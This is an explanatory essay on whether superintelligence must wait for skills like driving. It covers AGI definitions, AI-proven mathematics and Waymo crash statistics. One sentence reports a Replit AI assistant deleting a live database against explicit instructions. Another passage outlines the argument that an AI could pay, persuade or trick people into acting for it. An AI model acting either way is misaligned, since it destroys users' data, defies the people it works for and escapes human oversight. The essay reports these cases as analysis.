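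Checking also helps during training, because it gives the model a clear signal of what worked. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy has since said that tasks with reliably checkable results improve fastest, and that he has "never felt more behind as a programmer". Narayanan accepts that AI is much better at verifiable tasks than at others. In July 2026, language models seemed to him nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, apart from possible exceptions in narrow areas. The Riemann proof came four months later. It fits his point about verifiable tasks, but it makes his doubts about creativity harder to maintain, at least in mathematics, because a checker can only confirm a proof that something else has found.

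The objection is much weaker where a check is incomplete. A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still contain a security hole, which is why Karpathy compares production software to driving. Other work has no agreed answer to check against. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of preparing a legal filing, where competent lawyers can disagree about strategy. Sometimes a check exists but is very slow. Clinical trials can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and an AI that proposes a hundred times as many drugs doesn't shorten any single trial.

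Some digital mistakes can't be undone either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In their own customer-service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. By contrast, a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again. The important factor is whether someone can detect a failure and easily reverse it, which doesn't depend on whether the task is physical.

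In AI research, a researcher can often measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, but deciding which questions are worth asking takes judgement that no program can score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test of this judgement in which agents received the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had spent months forming their own ideas of a good answer. But they found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, and the investigators, who spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, concluded that the agents lacked judgement.

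## The view that superintelligence need not wait for everyday skills

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think that driving has almost nothing to do with when it will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In both works, machines become superintelligent without first having to master everyday physical tasks, though neither work is mainly about driving.

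### Why driving may be the wrong test

On this view, a machine can be weak at one task without being weak at another. The abilities that would make a superintelligence powerful are research, engineering, planning and persuasion, and these can pass human level while physical skill lags behind.

Hardly anyone disputes that a machine can be very good at one task and unable to do another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play draughts. People's abilities are more closely linked, but even in people, physical skill is a poor guide to thinking ability. Someone paralysed from the neck down can't load a dishwasher, but nobody thinks this limits how good a physicist they can be.

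An AI that far surpassed people at research and engineering could invent medicines, weapons and better computers. Skill at planning and persuasion would let it get things done in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. They argue that an AI connected to the internet could get people to do physical work for it by paying, persuading or tricking them. An AI that can earn money and send email doesn't need to be able to drive, because it can hire a driver.

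There are also practical reasons to expect cognitive work to advance first. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, code and argument, but have no comparable record of the grips and movements involved in housework. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model on problems overnight, whereas a robot has to practise in real time. AI companies also have an interest in automating programming because they do so much of it themselves.

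The first milestone in *AI 2027* is a superhuman coder, which does the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. Next comes an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, then one that is vastly better at it, and finally one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Each system speeds up work on the next. In the scenario, large numbers of new robots appear in 2028, after superintelligent systems have helped design them.

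If events went this way, the lower-bound argument would be wrong about the order. A superintelligence in the *AI 2027* sense would have to understand roadworks, since understanding them is a cognitive task. But it might gain that understanding late, or surpass human researchers first and then work out how to build a good driving system. The lack of a car that can drive anywhere would then not show how close superintelligence was.

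The argument is weaker for driving than for housework, because clumsy hands can't explain why a car enters a construction zone. The mistake might come from something particular to driving, such as having to decide in a fraction of a second with software built for one job. But if the cause were a poor grasp of unusual situations, the same weakness could show up when AI does research.

Planning poses a different problem for this view, because it is both a common part of everyday life and one of the four abilities the view relies on. Williams raises the possibility of AI models that can solve the toughest mathematics problems but "struggle to plan a wedding". That failure would count against the view much more than dropping a plate would. Everyday tasks that need no body, such as organising an event, are therefore a fairer test of the view than driving is.

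### Which definitions of AGI include physical tasks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, explicitly leaves physical tasks out of its definition of AGI, though it counts physical ability as adding to a system's generality. The definition does require the ability to learn new skills. The paper grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Higher levels correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and at the top level, which the paper equates with superintelligence, the system outperforms everyone.

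*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and gives each 10% of the total score. The domains include mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its abilities were uneven even within purely cognitive work.

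Other definitions include physical tasks. Brooks's standard, that an AGI must be able to do what people can be taught to do, is the broadest. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a narrower one in a question about when the first general AI will be announced. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour conversational test against expert judges, score highly on exam and programming benchmarks, and control robot hardware well enough to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from its instructions.

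| Definition | Standard the AI must meet | Physical tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Anything people can be taught to do | Yes |
| Metaculus | Conversation, exams, programming and building a model car | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | No, but vision and reaction time count |

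A machine might beat every specialist at science, law and programming, and see and hear as well as anyone, but be unable to control a car or a robot arm. Morris and colleagues could place it at the top level in *Levels of AGI*, and it could score 100% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. It wouldn't count as AGI under Brooks's definition or Metaculus's. The choice of definition therefore settles part of the dispute over whether AGI could come before self-driving cars, since Brooks's definition rules that out and the one in *Levels of AGI* allows it.

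The two cognitive definitions also differ in how they treat gaps in ability. "Most cognitive tasks" allows a few serious weaknesses, but under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with no long-term memory could score at most 90%, however good it was at mathematics. Their vision and speed domains also cover much of what a driver needs, apart from controlling the car. A machine that could never make sense of a busy junction might therefore fall short of their definition, even though it doesn't mention driving.

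A sceptic can accept that AGI needs no body and still predict that a machine without ordinary perception and common sense will be a poor scientist. That prediction can be tested against what machines without bodies have achieved.

### The mathematics of late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased internal model. The papers were in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced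 math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, a success rate that would be useless for driving but is valuable where failures do little harm.

One of the most important papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on the line where it is exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved that there are none with real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip. The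 number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the first bound is about a hundred trillion and the second is about a hundred million.

OpenAI released a version of this proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. Lean checks that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to the same post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture,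 open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed about six weeks later. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. Written out, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities made four checks. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the code matches the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves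 been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified problem and steering the work towards a setting where the same approach might succeed. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, but Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

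On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere has a two-dimensional surface, and the four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent surface in five-dimensional space. Michael Freedman showed in 1982 how to recognise every space that matches this sphere continuously, meaning that points correspond one to one with no tearing in either direction. The conjecture was that any such space also matches the sphere smoothly, with no kinks in the correspondence. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. Both it and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous, but the cube root's graph is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there.

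To refute the conjecture, the model had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously and then rule out every possible smooth match. It gave two proofs. One counts monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics, and Lean has checked that proof for one such space. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The second proof doesn't have a Lean version yet, so Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invited readers to have their own AIs work on one. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but OpenAI's six papers report infinitely many.

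### From mathematics to other abilities

These results are strong evidence for the first step of the argument. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without first learning to drive. Deep Blue had already surpassed people at chess without everyday skills, but chess has a fixed board and a short list of rules. The 2026 proofs needed new ideas drawn from several fields, and at least one of the models behind them is general-purpose. In mathematics, at least, high-level research does not require a toddler's grasp of the physical world.

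The proofs are weaker evidence about research in general. People chose the 4,000 problems, and Morrison and others had spent years developing one of the methods used to settle the Poincaré conjecture. The proofs don't test the ability to choose a worthwhile question, which is a large part of a scientist's job.

The proofs also don't test planning or persuasion. If a car's mistakes aren't evidence about AI's ability to do research, then by the same reasoning, success in mathematics may not be evidence about its ability to run a company or win an election.

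Yudkowsky's answer, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, is that the methods that produced the ability should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might enrich it further. So mathematical skill doesn't have to carry over to engineering by itself, as long as developers can apply the same training to engineering.

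This avoids the difficulty, but it makes the conclusion depend on what people can test. Much of engineering can be tested, since a simulation can show whether a chip design meets its specification. Persuasion may be testable too, because a company can measure whether people changed their minds after a conversation. A plan that takes ten years to succeed or fail gives a developer almost nothing to train on. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore supports rapid progress in some of the four abilities much better than in others, and it is weakest for long-range planning.

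### Kelly's objection to a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that the idea of a superhuman threshold is a mistake. He rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it cleverer than a person.

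A single ranking of minds is hard to justify when their abilities vary independently. Suppose two minds differ in ten abilities, and each mind has an even, independent chance of being better at any one of them. The chance that one mind beats the other at all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. In nearly every other case, which mind is "smarter" depends on how much weight each ability gets. Human abilities aren't independent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score is of some use for comparing people, but it would be much less useful for comparing a person with Claude.

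If abilities don't fall on a single scale of difficulty, superintelligence has no single date of arrival. Machines passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s, and they may pass them at planning and persuasion decades apart. The sceptic reasons that a machine that can't drive can't do anything harder, which assumes such a scale. If abilities are separate, failure at driving is evidence only about those that depend on the same perception and judgement. For the same reason, solving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show that a machine could do every supposedly easier task.

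Kelly's objection doesn't rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, though. "Virtually all domains" means many separate comparisons, and a machine could win nearly all of them even if there is no overall scale of intelligence. Kelly doubts that one machine ever will, arguing that engineers can't optimise everything at once and that a general-purpose mind can't do as well as specialised ones. The Riemann proof counts against this, because Claude, the same model people use to write emails and fix software, helped find a proof that no specialised theorem-proving program had found.

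Kelly also compares thinking with physical strength. He points out that machines as a class have long surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The comparison is fair, but it offers little reassurance. Tractors, cranes and lorries together took over most heavy labour, even though none of them could climb stairs. A collection of AI systems that surpassed people at research, engineering and persuasion could be just as consequential, even if none of them could drive.

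## How safely driverless cars drive

Some cars can already drive with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to check how often its cars crash. By Waymo's own count, its cars have had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, counted crashes differently and found a smaller but still large reduction. The evidence is good for ordinary streets in a handful of American cities, but there is much less of it for freeways, deaths and other companies.

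### How a driverless car works

Many times a second, a driverless taxi works out what is around it, predicts what will happen next and chooses a path. Most use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras pick up colour, which matters for traffic lights. Radar measures speed directly and works in fog, and lidar gives the precise shape of nearby objects, even in the dark. Software combines the readings, finds the car's position on a detailed stored map and labels each object with a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or lorry.

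The software then estimates what each of them might do. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out to pass it, but might stop. The planning software compares many possible paths and looks for one that is legal, reasonably comfortable and safe even if the cyclist stops. A car that replans ten times a second at 30 miles per hour moves about 1.3 metres between plans. Early errors carry through to later stages, so a car that mistakes a worker directing traffic for an ordinary pedestrian will plan badly even if its planning software works perfectly.

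Engineers used to write much of the software in driverless cars as explicit rules, but most of it now relies on machine learning. The Chinese company Pony.ai first trains its software in basic driving skills and then has it practise difficult traffic scenes in simulation, learning from the results. In its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company argues that only this second stage can take a car beyond what human driving data contains and teach it to handle the many kinds of rare event. The company is making this claim to its investors, but the claim directly answers the objection that neural networks fail outside their training data.

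### The size of the services

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It aimed for 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The service reached 14 cities in September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later, it operated in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

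The main Chinese services are broadly similar in size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and covers a connected area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, was present in 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), but these include places such as London where it was still testing.

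Baidu's Apollo Go cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, while Waymo's drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone. By the middle of the year Apollo Go had covered more than 350 million kilometres, more than 240 million of them fully driverless, according to the Chinese financial site FintecDaily (2026). The driverless portion is about 150 million miles, more than half of Waymo's total at the time. Baidu calls its safety record excellent, but safety can't be judged from distance alone, without a matching count of crashes. The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars is therefore about Waymo.

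### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with the number that average human drivers would have had in the same places. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

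Waymo says its cars had 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.9482), and Waymo's cars had about three. The percentages for individual cities imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
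|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three crashes is such a small count that, even if we treat the 58 as exact, it is statistically compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. Three more serious crashes would cut the reduction to about 90%. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. In Karpathy's terms for reliability, the gap between 58 and 3 is about 1.3 nines in Waymo's favour.

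The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the expected number was 169 and Waymo's cars had 88, a reduction of only 48%. This makes sense if the cars' advantage comes mostly from their own driving. A car that never speeds or runs a red light can avoid most collisions at intersections, but it can't do much about a distracted driver behind it.

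### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

All of these reductions depend on an estimate of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and official figures for the distance people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's figures are for crashes per Waymo car, so the human figure has to be for crashes per human-driven car. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with total crashes per mile would understate the human rate by nearly half.

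The researchers also adjust for where Waymo drives. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each district's human crash rate by its share of Waymo's miles. The resulting benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. They can't similarly adjust for time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

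People don't report every crash, whereas Waymo has to report even very minor ones to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers multiply the recorded number by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the correction. The researchers make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if people fail to report some of those too, the true reductions are a little larger than published.

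The benchmark covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The 95% figure therefore doesn't apply to the freeway construction zones that caused problems for Waymo in California. The cities in the data also get little snow.

A subtler problem is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, while a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Hubbard reported that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to doubt that empty seats explain the whole reduction in injuries, but they probably explain some of it.

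### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), accounted for unreported crashes by removing the driverless-car crashes that people would not have reported, rather than adding an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer. They judged that 22% of the crashes would, or might, have been reported.

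Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%. The results for individual cities vary widely:

| Urban area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
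|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in little more than half a million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark for human drivers.

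In San Francisco, the two methods disagree about how dangerous human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, while Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it relies more on a model.

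A rough check suggests that the choice changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not remove it. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all cities, which is 55% below the institute's overall human rate of 1.49. Even this comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported.

The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers judged the crashes independently of Waymo but relied on the company for its mileage. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company, because American law doesn't require companies to publish their driverless miles and the others had released few or no figures.

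### Crash types and insurance claims

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes the other companies by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless cars have, without using mileage. Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the companies' crash reports into the categories of a national sample of crashes involving human drivers.

Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large, and the share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 19% to 56% as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it.

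These results can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged. But they fit the pattern in Waymo's data, and they come from a different comparison group. A known weakness of the sorting is that companies write the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contact points.

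Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, human drivers would have drawn about 75 property damage claims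 and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Against drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Claims also reflect who was to blame better than crash counts do, since a driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo has little basis for a claim against Waymo. But two injury claims is a very small sample, and Waymo helped with the study. Pony AI's insurance costs hint at similar results in China. The company reports that insuring one of its latest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Premiums depend on more than safety, but insurers lose money if they set them too low.

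These results may not hold in a new city. Waymo's crash comparison covers five metropolitan areas, about a third of those where it now operates. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas to build a statistical model that helps insurers set prices for driverless cars. Individual cities had so little crash data that the model gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% when estimating its crash rate, and took the rest from the wider data. Each software release can also change the risk.

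### What the data can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can drive for years without learning much about its death rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to go. They used the national rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−λm), where λ is the death rate per mile. To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, we need this chance to be no more than 5%:

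m = ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to this figure, but the formula assumes no deaths, and at least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him.

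A fair comparison has to include both deaths, even though someone else ran into the Waymo each time, because human death rates also include people who were hit through no fault of their own drivers. To show that it is safer than human drivers, a fleet with two deaths needs to have driven far enough that a human-level driver would have had only a 5% chance of two or fewer. At the national death rate, that distance is 578 million miles.

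The national rate isn't a very good match for Waymo, however. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. On surface streets in the four urban areas they studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This higher rate makes the test easier to pass:

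| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the national rate | Miles needed at the four-city rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo was just short of the four-city threshold at the end of June and less than halfway to the national one. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes them in its serious-injury category instead of reporting them separately. According to Jang, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles as of December 2025, so it has been adding roughly 17 million a month. At that pace it would have passed the four-city threshold of 286 million miles during the summer, but one more fatal crash would have raised the threshold to 352 million. Passing it would show only that the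 cars are safer than people, not by how much.

Other evidence points towards fewer deaths. Serious injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash, and those crashes have fallen sharply. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of human crashes can't include a death that only a machine would cause. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a rival that has since shut down its service, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

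### The critics

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal regulator, has long argued that driverless cars are less safe than their makers suggest. In earlier work on California crash reports, she found that driverless cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The main reply is that driverless companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the crashes they examined were too minor for a reasonable person to report, and removing those crashes reverses the result.

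Cummings has also warned about phantom braking, where a car brakes hard for something that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it. This could make a driverless car dangerous even if it rarely hit anyone itself. If it happened often, Waymo's cars would be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often. That estimate is based on 13 crashes, so the lower rate could be due to chance, but a large increase is very unlikely.

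Another complaint is that average human drivers are a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. But suppose that impaired and reckless drivers caused half of the expected crashes while covering almost no distance. Everyone else would then have had about 29 serious crashes and about 512 injury crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes, or 90% fewer, and 183 injury crashes, or 64% fewer. It would still do better than the remaining drivers, though perhaps not better than the most careful of them.

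Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all. He argues that a car can have a low overall crash rate and still be unacceptable, for example if it drives negligently in some situations or shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians. A person who drives through a red light can't excuse it by pointing to a clean record. Koopman has also stressed that we can conclude very little about deaths from the miles driven so far, especially as the software keeps changing.

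Waymo's data answers part of this. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%, so there is no sign that the cars protect their passengers by endangering other people. On negligence, Waymo partly agrees with him. It says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It says it settles that before each release through a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Outsiders can check the crash counts far more easily than they can check that argument.

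The crash record is enough to refute the unqualified claim that AI can't drive safely, but it barely measures how well the cars handle situations that confuse them. If one of its cars stops unexpectedly, Waymo counts any collision with it, but a stop that only holds up traffic doesn't appear in the crash record.

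## Where driverless cars fail and how much they rely on people

Since autumn 2025 Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, blocked junctions during a power cut and repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. These failures caused few if any injuries, so they barely appear in Waymo's crash record, but they show how the cars behave, and how people help, when the software has trouble interpreting a scene.

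### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

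On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who described a car that went through cones, swerved around lorries and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 cars it had equipped to drive on freeways without a driver. A Waymo recall usually means new software, which the company installs itself because it owns the cars.

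Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. The new software version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and the cars returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

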